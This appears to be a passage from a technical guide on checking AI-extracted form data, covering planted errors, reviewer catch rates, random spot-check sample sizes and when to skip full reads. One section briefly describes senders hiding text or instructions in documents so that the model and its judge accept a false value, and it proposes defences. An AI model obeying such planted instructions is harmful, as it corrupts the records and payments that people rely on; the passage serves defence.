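Checking 60 planted errors mixed into the batch's 3,000 flagged fields costs $15, at $0.25 each. Preparing them costs more than that, but the team can reuse them with different reviewers. If reviewers catch 48 of the 60, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. That is precise enough to correct the assumptions in the cost calculations, but not to compare five reviewers who have each seen 12 planted errors. Someone who catches 9 of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about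 47% to 91%, so judging individuals takes several months of results.

The kinds of errors a team plants strongly affect the catch rate it measures. Lijo planted several kinds in his financial briefs. His AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, because they left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Real mistakes that the model made on labelled fields are a better test than random digits. They should be planted in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including values taken from the wrong line and answers wrongly left blank. Each planted value should come with the quotation and explanation that the model would have given, or reviewers will learn to recognise the ones without them.

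The test also needs some labelled fields with their correct values intact, to show how often reviewers change a value that was right. Without these fields, a reviewer who rejected every value would catch every planted error and appear to be checking perfectly. In *Think Before You Accept*, four of the eight writing suggestions were sound and four were flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have been right only half the time.

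Planting errors may improve the checking as well as measure it. If 2.1% of the flagged values are wrong, planting an equal number of errors doubles the share to 4.2%. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows this spends about 10 more seconds on each field, and the catch rate rises from 38% to 69%. This works only if reviewers know that the queue contains planted errors, and telling them is also fairer.

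Feedback on missed errors makes sense because reviewers otherwise never learn what they overlooked and can easily believe that they catch everything. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Sarti and colleagues tested it, so a team that introduces it should check whether catch rates improve. Beck and colleagues did test paying for accuracy, by offering half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and found that it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so a larger bonus that is easier to win might have more effect.

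### Limiting the workload

A team with too many flagged fields will get through them by spending less time on each. Checking all 3,000 fields for 42 seconds each takes 35 hours. If the team has only 10 hours, it can spend 12 seconds on each field, or 36 seconds on each of the 1,000 fields with the lowest scores.

The better choice depends on how much of that time reviewers spend opening the document and finding the right place. In the invented batch, the 1,000 lowest-scoring fields contain 320 errors and all 3,000 contain 640. If reviewers can start comparing at once, then by Lijo's formula, spending 12 seconds on every field would catch about 350 errors, while spending 36 seconds on each of the 1,000 lowest-scoring fields would catch about 290. If finding the place takes the first 10 seconds, checking every field would catch only about 80 errors, and checking the lowest-scoring 1,000 would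 catch about 260.

This is a reason to give reviewers all the flagged fields from one document together, so they open it only once. If reviewers still don't have time to check them all, the organisation should lower the threshold openly and record the expected increase in errors. Otherwise reviewers will in effect lower it themselves by approving fields they have barely looked at, and the records will show those fields as checked.

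There is no well-supported figure for how many fields a person can check in an hour. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but some of that change was probably due to practice. A team can find its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. Shorter sessions waste little time if reviewers have other work to do.

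Long exposure to AI may also weaken the skills that review depends on. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. A single study of that design can't establish what caused the drop. As a precaution, reviewers could fill in a few complete forms by hand each month, which would take little time, and the results can serve as labelled fields.

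### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer doubles the work of checking but still misses many of the same errors as the first, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. With the mix of errors and the catch rates from the first example in this section, one reviewer misses 40% of the errors and two together miss 22%. If their misses were independent, two would miss only 16%. Nearly nine tenths of the errors that both miss are values that break a rule. Clearer definitions and a program that applies the rule would prevent more of these errors than a third reviewer would.

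Even the 22% holds only if neither reviewer influences the other, so the second shouldn't see the first one's decision. Each may also check less carefully if they expect the other to catch any mistakes. If both see the model's value, their agreement is weaker evidence that the value is correct. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people can overstate the quality of their work when the same machine suggestion has influenced them all. When a field is important enough for two people, it is better for one of them to enter the value without seeing the model's answer.

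### Recognising approval without checking

Organisations often track the approval rate, the share of flagged fields that reviewers leave unchanged. A rate of 98% may mean that the model is very accurate and flags too many fields, or that reviewers aren't reading the documents. The approval rate alone can't show which, because it doesn't measure how many of the flagged values were wrong.

In the invented batch, 640 of the 3,000 flagged values are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would change 21% and approve 79%. More generally, the expected *edit rate*, the share of flagged values that a reviewer changes, is

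(share wrong × catch rate) + (share right × share of right values changed)

The table uses four invented reviewers as examples. In these examples, each reviewer checks the whole batch, and every correction they make to a wrong value is right.

| Reviewer | Wrong values corrected | Right values changed | Edit rate | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 576 of 640 | 24 of 2,360 | 20% | 88 |
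| Hasty | 256 of 640 | 24 of 2,360 | 9% | 408 |
| Overeager | 320 of 640 | 280 of 2,360 | 20% | 600 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 640 | 0 of 2,360 | 0% | 640 |

A low edit rate is strong evidence of a problem. Dividing the edit rate by the share of values that are wrong gives the largest share of errors the reviewer could have caught, so someone who changes 6% of these fields can't have caught more than 28% of the errors. An edit rate near 21% is much weaker evidence of good work, because the careful and overeager reviewers both have that rate, yet the overeager one leaves nearly seven times as many errors.

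A reviewer who checks 300 of these fields should encounter about 64 wrong values, but the number could range from about 50 to 78 by chance alone, and more widely if the errors cluster in certain documents. The comparison also requires that reviewers get similar work, since someone who handles only faxes will have more to correct. The expected share has to come from labelled fields, because an estimate based on past corrections leaves out the errors that reviewers missed.

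The system should count only edits that change the meaning of a value. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners. Of the 141 who used AI to draft notes and answered questions about errors, 44% reported errors in 10–30% of the documentation, but 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. Many of those corrections were probably matters of style. On a form, changing "Brightstone Mfg" to "Brightstone Manufacturing" would raise the edit rate without correcting an error.

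If the edit rate falls from 20% to 10% over a few months, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Planted errors can help tell which happened, because their number doesn't depend on the model. If reviewers still catch as many as before, the model has probably improved. A low count of errors found by people isn't enough on its own to show that the model makes few errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms.

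Time per field is easy to record, but within the normal range it is a poor measure of quality. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. When the researchers allowed for other differences between people, those who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also changed more correct values. Time is useful mainly for spotting extremely fast approvals. If it takes at least five seconds to find and compare a value, a reviewer who approves it after one second can't have checked it. The system can also record whether the reviewer opened the right page. A strict minimum time is less useful, because people can wait before they click.

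Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject everything, though they doubt that such controls would change the general pattern. A manager can sensibly use review times and edit rates to choose which reviewers to look at, and planted errors to test whether they miss mistakes. Before blaming a reviewer, the manager should check whether the queue was too long or the definitions were unclear, since either produces the same figures as approving without checking. If the reviewer has been approving without checking, the fields they approved since their last satisfactory result go back into the queue. Reviewing 600 fields again at $0.25 each costs $150.

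## Spot-checking the accepted fields

Reviewers never see the 160 wrong values among the 17,000 accepted fields in the invented batch, so an organisation can learn about them only by checking some of those fields.

### What the corrections leave out

The review queue can look the same whether or not the error rate among accepted fields has risen. Suppose reviewers correct 21% of the flagged values this month, as they did last month. The accepted-field error rate may still be 0.94%, or it may have risen to 5% because a supplier's new layout leads the model to make mistakes that score 0.99.

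*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem, in which a human decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients have the definitive test.

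Stelmack (2021), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Coding of the 2021 Canadian Census Using fastText*, ran into this problem while evaluating a program that assigns codes to written census answers. Testing the program on records that experts had already corrected would have made it look worse than it was, because the experts had mostly seen difficult answers. Similarly, a team that applied the 21% error rate from its review queue to the accepted fields would overestimate their error rate more than twentyfold.

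The sample of accepted fields has to be random and ignore the score, because the most worrying errors have high scores and checking only the lowest-scoring fields doesn't help much. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits over a panel of model judges whenever there is money for them, because the audits' validity depends on how the evaluator draws the sample and needs no assumptions about the judges. Lawyers do something similar when software sorts documents for a court case. In an "elusion test", described in ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, they read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside, to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

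### The procedure

1. Define the batch, such as all fields accepted in one week with the same model, prompt and schema.
2. Draw fields from the full list with a random number generator. Include the blank ones.
3. Give the checker the document and the field's description, but not the model's value or score.
4. Compare the two answers. A second person settles any difference without knowing which answer came from the model.
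5. Record each error and its likely cause, and calculate the upper bound on the error rate with the binomial formula used for setting the threshold.
6. Compare the result with the audit limit and follow a rule written in advance.

Under that rule, the team continues if the upper bound is below the limit and suspends automatic acceptance if the estimated error rate reaches the limit. If the estimate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it, the team checks more fields.

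Teams often skip the third step. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) notes that litigation teams seldom use the independent assessments needed for a valid estimate of how many relevant documents a search found.

Checkers also make mistakes. Stelmack reports that when two census coders agreed on a code, an expert agreed with them only about 70% of the time. The coders had the same training and often asked each other's opinion. For a printed date, one checker is probably enough. For categories, a better approach is the one Kornbau (2016) describes in *Automating Processes for the U.S. Census Business Register* for the Autocoder, a program that assigns industry codes to new businesses. Two experts code each sampled record independently, and a third settles the 20–25% they disagree on.

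### How many fields to check

These are the smallest samples that support a claim with 95% confidence, if errors are independent:

| Claim | Fields needed if none is wrong | Fields needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Published spot checks are often much smaller. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random, and confirmed all 24 of the random items. The paper estimates that the resulting data are about as accurate as fully manual work, but 24 correct items show only that the error rate is below about 12%. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) reports that all 49 records randomly sampled from those accepted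 by both of its automatic graders were correct, which implies an error rate below about 6%.

In the invented batch, a sample of 300 accepted fields would contain about three errors on average. Three errors give an upper bound of 2.6% on the error rate, although the true rate is 0.94%. A team that hopes to stay below 1% can't use 1% as its audit limit, because a process that meets that target would keep failing the audit. A limit of 2% is workable with a sample of 600 fields, where six errors give a bound just under 2%.

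Whether 2% is tolerable depends on the consequences of the errors. Clinical trials are stricter: Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, used a limit of 50 errors per 10,000 fields, or 0.5%, which they call relatively arbitrary. They also cite an industry survey in which the most popular limits for critical variables were 10 errors per 10,000 fields and zero. A sample can't show that there are no errors, so a team with a limit of zero has to check every critical field. For the ICON6 cancer trial, staff compared the data behind the main result with the original forms for all 486 patients, according to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*.

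### When errors share a cause

Errors cluster within forms, so the team has to allow for the design effect in spot checks too. It can estimate the effect in advance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of fields checked on each form, and *ρ* is the within-form correlation. *ρ* is 0 if an error in one field makes errors in the others no more or less likely, and 1 if the fields on a form are always either all correct or all wrong.

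Suppose the team checks all 17 accepted fields on each sampled form, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.6, so 300 fields give the team about as much information as 115 independent ones. If the team finds no errors, it can claim an error rate below about 2.6%, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent.

Checking one field per form avoids the loss but means opening many more documents. If opening a document takes a minute and each field takes 15 seconds, these three designs give about the same precision as 300 independent fields:

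| Fields checked per form | Design effect | Forms opened | Fields checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 1.5 | 75 | 450 | 3.1 hours |
| 17 | 2.6 | 46 | 782 | 4.0 hours |

A few fields from each of many forms is the cheapest choice here. The team can estimate the correlation from its labelled fields.

Clustering can matter even when errors within a cluster are only weakly correlated. Nahm and colleagues mention an audit of an epilepsy trial that checked 3,250 fields from five patients and found 139 errors. With 650 fields per patient, a correlation of 0.01 between errors in the same patient's fields would give a design effect of about 7.5, making the sample equivalent to about 430 independent fields. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that their sample sizes assume independent errors.

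### Checking some fields more heavily

A simple random sample contains few of the rare fields. If 850 of the 17,000 accepted fields are account numbers, a sample of 600 will include about 30. The team can instead draw 300 account numbers and 300 other fields, and then weight each result by the number of fields it represents:

| Group | Accepted fields | Checked | Errors found | Fields each one represents | Estimated errors |
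|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | 850 | 300 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| All other fields | 16,150 | 300 | 3 | 53.8 | 161.5 |
| Total | 17,000 | 600 | 4 | | 164.3 |

The estimated error rate is 164.3 in 17,000, or 0.97%. Dividing the four errors by the 600 sampled fields would give 0.67%. That is too low because account numbers, which are more accurate than the other fields, make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the batch.

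The ordinary binomial bound doesn't apply to a weighted total. A simple substitute is to calculate a 97.5% bound for each group and weight the two bounds in the same way, which gives about 2.8% here. That is higher than the 2% from a simple sample of 600 with six errors, so the team pays for its knowledge of the account numbers with a less precise overall figure. (It could also check the remaining 550 account numbers for about $140 and stop estimating.)

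In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 statements that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found 2 errors among 89 random statements and 3 among 11 on which model judges disagreed. The raw error rate is 5%, but disputed statements were rare in the full set, so weighting them accordingly lowers the estimate to 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of the 14,274 accepted statements. Two of the five errors, in different answers, gave the same wrong heart rate threshold (175 beats per minute instead of 170), so errors can share a cause across documents too.

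Disagreement between judges predicted individual errors well in that study, but sampling by disagreement can be a poor way to estimate the overall error rate. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), it needed markedly more human labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The paper's own method, which learns where the human answers vary most and samples there, saved 10.4% of the labels. For most teams, that saving is too small to justify the added complexity. They can estimate the rate from a plain random sample and send disputed fields to reviewers separately.

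Sampling each confidence level separately also lets reviewers decide separately how to handle each one. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, a language model rejected papers it judged irrelevant, and the researchers sampled its rejections by confidence level. They found no mistakes among 90 high-confidence rejections, so they accepted the rest of that group unread, with an upper bound of about 4% on its error rate. Among 60 medium-confidence rejections, 9 needed further review.

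### A schedule

A new process has no record, so the first batches need the most checking. For a team with a batch like the invented one every week, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Stage | Accepted fields checked each week | When to move |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 600 | To 100 after four batches in a row pass |
| Steady running | 100 | Back to 600 after four or more errors in a week, or after any change |
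| New model, prompt, schema or document source | 600 from the affected fields | To 100 after four batches in a row pass |

While the model stays the same, the team can combine results from several weeks, so six weeks of 100 fields each make a sample of 600. When the model changes, the team has to start a new sample, because results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The scores may also need recalibrating.

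Nahm and colleagues' network reduced its checks in a similar way. At first, auditors visited every research site twice. After the early results were well below the limit, most sites with a good first audit no longer needed a second, but the plan still called for another visit to one of them, chosen at random. Keeping a small chance of an audit is sensible, partly because people may take more care when they expect one, as Nahm and colleagues suggest.

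The US Bureau of Labor Statistics went further when its documents changed. In 2019 a program assigned about 85% of the codes in its survey of workplace injuries and illnesses. For 2020 the bureau returned every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because the program's training data contained nothing similar. After the bureau added those cases to the training data, the program's share of the coding rose to about 92%.

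A supplier may change its invoice without telling anyone, so it helps to track figures that need no labels, such as how often each field is blank. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) recommends this for insurance claims, along with building a new template when an unfamiliar format exceeds 5% of the volume. A sudden shift in these figures is a good reason to draw a larger sample, though it doesn't measure the error rate.

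### Looking more than once

The 95% in a spot check applies to one look at one sample. Under the schedule above, a process with a steady error rate of 0.94% has about a 1.5% chance of producing four or more errors in a given week's 100 fields. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than half. The team can accept this because a false alarm only leads to some extra checking.

The opposite mistake, adding fields until the upper bound drops below the limit, is more serious because it gives a bad process many chances to pass by luck. The protocol for an Australian physiotherapy trial, *Effectiveness of a physiotherapist-led triage and treatment service on WAITing time*, has a similar rule. Staff check 10% of the manually entered survey data. If more than 10% of the sample is wrong, they draw another with a limit of 9%, then 8%, and so on until one passes. The falling limit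 makes a lucky pass less likely, but the protocol includes no calculation of how much.

A team can correct for repeated looks by planning them. Suppose the audit limit is 2% and the team plans two looks, each at 97.5% confidence. It checks 600 fields first, passes the batch if they contain at most five errors, and suspends acceptance if they contain 12 or more. If they contain 6 to 11, it checks another 600 and passes the batch only if the 1,200 fields together contain at most 14 errors. With a single look, the team could have passed the batch with six errors in the first 600.

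A *sequential test* lets the team decide after every field whether to stop. A simple version keeps a running number that starts at 1. Each correct field multiplies it by 0.991 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.011, and each wrong field multiplies it by 0.009 ÷ 0.02, or 0.45. Each factor is the probability of that result if the error rate is 0.9%, divided by its probability if the rate is 2%. When the number reaches 20, the team can stop and claim a rate below 2%. If the true rate were 2% or more, the number would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20, however many fields the team checked.

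This flexibility requires some extra checking. With no errors, the sequential test needs 269 fields, compared with 149 for a fixed sample, and each error adds about 72. The sequential test suits a team that wants to watch results continuously, while a fixed sample is easier to plan and explain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies related methods to alarms about models already in use, and adds machine-made labels to a small number of human ones so that the alarm comes sooner.

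Factories use a third approach, *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks part of each delivery and accepts or rejects the whole of it. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a new edition of its main standard for this, ISO 2859-1, in January 2026. The standard also covers records and administrative procedures. Its most useful feature for form processing is a set of switching rules, which make inspection lighter when quality stays good, tighten it when defects increase, and stop sampling altogether if quality keeps getting worse. According to BSI's *What is BS ISO 2859-1*, the new edition also formalises skipping inspection of some deliveries and adds requirements for who may qualify.

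Passing such an inspection is weaker evidence than a 95% bound. For example, a hypothetical plan might accept a batch if 300 sampled fields contain at most six errors. A batch with an error rate of 0.94% would pass about 97% of the time, which protects a good supplier from unfair rejection. But a batch with 2% errors would pass about 61% of the time, and one with 3% about 20%. The switching rules partly compensate for this over a series of batches, but they can't help much with a one-time payment run.

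### Documents written to mislead

Some senders want the form to be wrong. Their documents may contain hidden text that a program can read, instructions to the model, or a false amount shown more prominently than the real one. A judge model that reads the same text may make the same mistake, so the wrong value can get a high score and skip review.

A random draw is useful because the sender can't influence it. The team should draw the sample after extraction and keep the selection secret, since anyone can plan around a rule such as "every fiftieth form". The checker should work from the page image, where hidden text doesn't appear.

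In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use random checks to adjust the threshold, with a rule that holds even if an opponent chooses the documents after seeing earlier audits. A person checks every field below the threshold and a random share of those above it, and each error found moves the threshold. Suppose the team checks 2% of the accepted fields and wants to miss at most 20% of all errors. With a step size of 0.001, an error found among the flagged fields lowers the threshold by 0.0002, while one found among the accepted fields raises it by 0.039. The second change is much larger because each error found among the accepted fields represents about 50.

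This works even if the scores are not calibrated. However, the paper's formula guarantees that the expected share of escaped errors is within 10 percentage points of the target only after about 10,500 errors, or 13 batches like the invented one. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the person checking is always right and count every error equally.

That last assumption matters for fraud, where a single field can be worth more than all the others. In a sample of 600 from 17,000 accepted fields, each field has a 3.5% chance of being selected, so a random audit will almost certainly miss one forged account number. Random audits are better suited to measuring common problems than to catching rare ones. Comparing account numbers with those on file is a better defence, because the sender doesn't control that record. Reviewers should also read in full any document that contains instructions to a machine.

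### When a batch exceeds the audit limit

The first step after a bad sample is to have people review the fields that would otherwise be accepted automatically, at least in the affected group. The Census Bureau reviews about 8,000 Autocoder records every three months and investigates after two consecutive samples exceed the tolerance. In 2015 the program coded more than 2.8 million records, so some 700,000 more would have gone through between a first bad sample and a second. That delay may be an acceptable way to avoid false alarms in business statistics, but it can be expensive in an accounts department, which could pay incorrect invoices in the meantime.

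The next step is to look for a common cause among the errors. Kornbau writes that the Census Bureau usually corrects the dictionaries the program relies on. Raising the score cutoff, so that people code more records, is a last resort that the bureau had never needed. The same order makes sense for forms. If a new invoice layout leads the model to confuse two dates, a better field description may fix the fault, whereas a higher threshold would send thousands of correct fields to reviewers and might still miss errors that score 0.99. Automatic acceptance can resume when a fresh sample passes at the launch rate. That sample can't include the fields that revealed the fault, because the team designed the repair around them.

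The forms accepted before the audit still contain the same errors. Nahm and colleagues corrected random errors individually, but when an error was systematic, they used its cause to find and correct similar errors throughout the database. A team can do the same by searching for every accepted field with the same supplier, layout or model version as the incorrect one.

If the team can't find a cause, every field accepted since the last audit that passed is suspect. Four weekly batches contain 68,000 accepted fields, which would cost $17,000 to check at $0.25 each. Sampling each week separately may show when the errors began and shorten the list. The team should start with the fields where a mistake does the most harm and can still be undone, such as payments that haven't left the bank. It should also tell anyone who has already used the other fields which records are in doubt.

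## Deciding when nobody needs to read the whole form

An organisation pays whole invoices and decides whole claims, so a low error rate among accepted fields isn't enough to show that its process is safe. The organisation also needs to know how many forms contain an error that nobody will see, and whether having someone read every form in full would leave fewer forms with errors.

### From fields to forms

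Suppose a form has *m* accepted fields, each with an error rate of *r*, and the errors are independent. The chance that the form has no unseen errors is

(1 − *r*)ᵐ

In the invented batch of 1,000 forms, each form has 17 accepted fields, and 0.94% of the accepted fields are wrong. By the formula, 85% of the forms have no unseen errors, so about 15% have at least one. For 99% of the forms to have none, the error rate would have to be about 0.06%, which is ten errors in the 17,000 accepted fields instead of 160.

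Longer forms do worse. With 50 accepted fields and the same error rate, 38% of the forms would have an unseen error.

The errors that reviewers miss add to this. If reviewers catch 90% of the flagged errors in the batch, about 20% of the finished forms will still have a mistake. If they catch 60%, about 35% will.

### When errors cluster

Real errors are often not independent. The table shows GPT-5's results in Goh and Mueller's tests, next to the share of perfect documents that the formula predicts from field accuracy.

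| Documents | Fields per form | Fields right | Perfect documents predicted | Perfect documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |

On personal details, GPT-5 made an average of 1.2 errors per document. If these errors had been independent, about 70% of the documents would have had at least one. Only 54% did, and those documents averaged 2.2 errors each instead of 1.7. All five models in the study had their errors concentrated in fewer documents than independence would predict, which left more documents without errors. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, got 26% of the documents completely right, compared with the 14% the formula predicts.

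One likely reason is that some documents are harder than others. Another is that a single mistake can make two fields wrong, such as when a model puts the city in the county field and leaves the city field blank.

Differences between *fields* have the opposite effect and lower the share of perfect forms. If one field is always right and another is right 80% of the time, 80% of the forms are perfect, compared with 81% if each field is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. The 30% in the table is therefore the highest share possible with independent errors at the same average accuracy. Uneven fields may also explain the low result for insurance claims, although those percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 claims, in which a difference of five points is one or two claims.

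On the three short forms, the formula was roughly right, so a team shouldn't rely on errors clustering in the same forms to make up for a poor field error rate. It can check by counting how many of its labelled forms have at least one wrong accepted field. Even without that count, 160 unseen errors can affect at most 160 of the 1,000 forms. If every affected form had two errors, they would affect 80.

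Clustering also helps a team choose which forms to read. If a reviewer corrects two or three flagged fields on one form, the accepted fields on that form are more suspect than usual, and the reviewer already has the document open. The team can use its labelled forms to work out how many corrections should trigger a full read.

A score for the whole form can also trigger a review, but it can't replace the field scores. Goh and Mueller found that a judge asked about the form as a whole regularly missed mistakes in certain fields, while one that had to score every field caught them.

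Harikrishnan and colleagues suggest accepting a document only when its essential fields clear the thresholds for both value and location. They did not test this rule, and the share of forms it would accept depends on how many fields are essential. Even with the value threshold alone, if each field independently has an 85% chance of clearing it, 4% of forms would pass when all 20 fields are essential and 44% would pass when five are.

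### Comparing skipping with a full read

People who read every field also miss errors. Let *s* be the share of the model's errors that are flagged, *k* the catch rate on flagged fields and *d* the catch rate in a full read. Reviewing only the flagged fields removes a share *s* × *k* of all the errors, and a full read removes a share *d*. Skipping the full read therefore leaves no more errors when

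*s* × *k* ≥ *d*

In the invented batch, the threshold flags 640 of the 800 errors, so *s* is 0.8. If reviewers catch 90% of those, they remove 72% of all errors. A full read leaves fewer errors only if its readers catch more than 72%. If reviewers catch only 60% of the flagged errors, full readers need to catch more than 48% of all errors to do better.

A reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a full read, because only 4% of all values are wrong, compared with about 21% of flagged values, so there is much less reason to look hard at each one. Under the assumptions used earlier for Lijo's model of checking time, a reviewer who knows these rates would catch 94% of the errors in flagged fields and 67% in a full read. Checking only the flagged fields would then remove 75% of all errors in 35 hours, while a full read would remove 67% in 93 hours.

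That is a calculation about an ideally efficient reviewer, and the argument has a weak point. A full reader also checks the flagged fields. Let *a* be the share of flagged errors that the full reader catches, and *u* the share of errors in accepted fields. Then

*d* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

and the condition for skipping becomes

*s* × (*k* − *a*) ≥ (1 − *s*) × *u*

If full readers checked the flagged fields as carefully as field reviewers do, *a* would equal *k*, and the left side would be zero. The full read would then catch more errors overall if it caught even one in the accepted fields. So, on error counts alone, skipping the full read is better only if people check the flagged fields less carefully when they have to read everything. With the batch's figures, if full readers catch 80% of the flagged errors instead of 90%, skipping is better only if they catch less than 40% of the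 errors in the accepted fields.

A team therefore needs to measure *k* and *d* on the same task. The published catch rates come from very different tasks, including emissions tables and messages to patients, so a team could justify almost any policy by taking *k* from one study and *d* from another. To test the methods fairly, a team can randomly split a set of labelled forms in half, have similar reviewers process each half by a different method, and compare the finished forms with the correct answers.

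The inequality leaves out correct values that reviewers change to wrong ones, but the same test would count them. A full read gives reviewers 16,840 more correct values that they could change by mistake. If they wrongly changed 1% of these, they would add 168 errors, more than the 160 they could remove from the accepted fields.

### When errors differ in cost

The inequality also gives a misspelt description the same weight as a wrong payment. Suppose the accepted fields in the batch include eight wrong invoice totals that cost $500 each, and every other error costs $20. A check costs $0.25, reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the fields they are sent, and people who read the whole form catch 70%.

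| What people check | Errors left | Loss from them | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged fields | 224 | $8,320 | $750 | $9,070 |
| Every field | 240 | $5,950 | $5,000 | $10,950 |
| Flagged fields and every total | 217 | $4,720 | $960 | $5,680 |

The full read leaves more errors than checking the flagged fields, but the remaining errors do less damage because the full read catches most of the wrong totals. It still costs more overall. The third option is by far the cheapest, and it works because the team knew in advance which field's errors would do serious damage.

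### A trial on physics exams

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when people don't review the answers a model is confident about. GPT-5.5 graded 520 handwritten exam submissions using the official marking schemes. In the second of two grading rounds, it also gave a confidence label for each part of a question and could ask for human review.

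They analysed what would happen at the camp that selects India's International Physics Olympiad team if examiners accepted every high-confidence part that had no review flag. Twenty-six candidates had each taken five exam papers there. The numbers in the second row below and the total number of large differences are estimates from rounded percentages in the paper.

| | Question parts | More than one point from the official score |
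|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,724 | 87 (5%) |
| Sent to an examiner | 174 | about 60 (about a third) |
| Total | 1,898 | about 147 (about 8%) |

A flagged part was about seven times as likely as an accepted one to be far from the official score, but the flags covered only about 40% of the large differences. In the terms used above, *s* is 0.4, so even examiners who never missed a flagged problem would fix only 40% of the large differences. Skipping the accepted parts would do as well as a full regrade only if the regrade caught 40% or less.

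When the model's mark differs from the official one, the model isn't always wrong, although a second examiner had checked each official mark. The model also produced the flags itself, and a trained scorer might do better. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the flags can help examiners decide what to look at first, but that an examiner still has to make the final judgement.

The 87 differences average more than three per candidate. Yet when the researchers totalled the model's uncorrected marks, the top five candidates were the same five that the examiners had chosen. Even many errors can have little effect on a total over about 70 question parts if they partly cancel.

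This protection is weaker near a cut-off. On an earlier national exam, which selects about 35–40 students for the camp, the model's top 40 included only 31 of the examiners' top 40. Errors in the same direction also don't cancel out, and in the first round the model tended to give too many marks. An organisation that uses its forms to calculate an average may therefore tolerate unseen errors that would be unacceptable if each form decided one person's case.

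### Errors that no field shows

Every field can match the document when the document itself is the wrong one. It may be a quotation instead of an invoice, a second copy of a bill that the company has already paid, or another patient's letter. Every score can still be 0.99, and spot checks of individual fields won't reveal the problem because the checker compares each value with the same wrong document.

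Fields can also contradict each other, as when a form records both no medication and a drug reaction. Rule checks catch only the contradictions that somebody anticipated. The form may also have no field for a margin note such as "cancelled, see new version".

Pathak and colleagues describe a student who had the right answer in the detailed working but wrote one that was wrong by a factor of two in the summary box. The model found the working and gave full marks, as the examiners had. A process that compared only the summary box with the page would have confirmed the wrong answer. Similarly, the cover sheet of a business document can misstate a total from page four.

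The model did worse when a mark depended on whether several things agreed. In the experimental papers, it had to judge whether a student's data, fitted line, uncertainty and conclusion supported each other. It differed from the official mark by more than one point on 14% of these parts, compared with 6% in the theory papers. When the researchers compared the components of each experimental mark separately, exact agreement rose from 56% to 77%. Each component carried fewer marks, which makes close agreement easier, but the result gives some support to splitting an overall judgement into specific questions.

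A form can include such questions as fields of their own:

- What kind of document is this?
- Which person or company does it concern, and does that match the record?
- Are all the pages here?
- Does it replace or cancel another document?
- Has the organisation already processed it?

A program can answer some of these questions by comparing the form with existing records. A person can answer the first two by glancing at the document. At ten seconds per form, that would take less than three hours for the whole batch. In practice it would take even less, because most of the forms have at least one flagged field, so a reviewer will open those documents anyway.

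The list won't include problems nobody has thought of. To look for those, someone should still read a small random sample of forms from beginning to end, including any text that has no corresponding field.

### What European law requires

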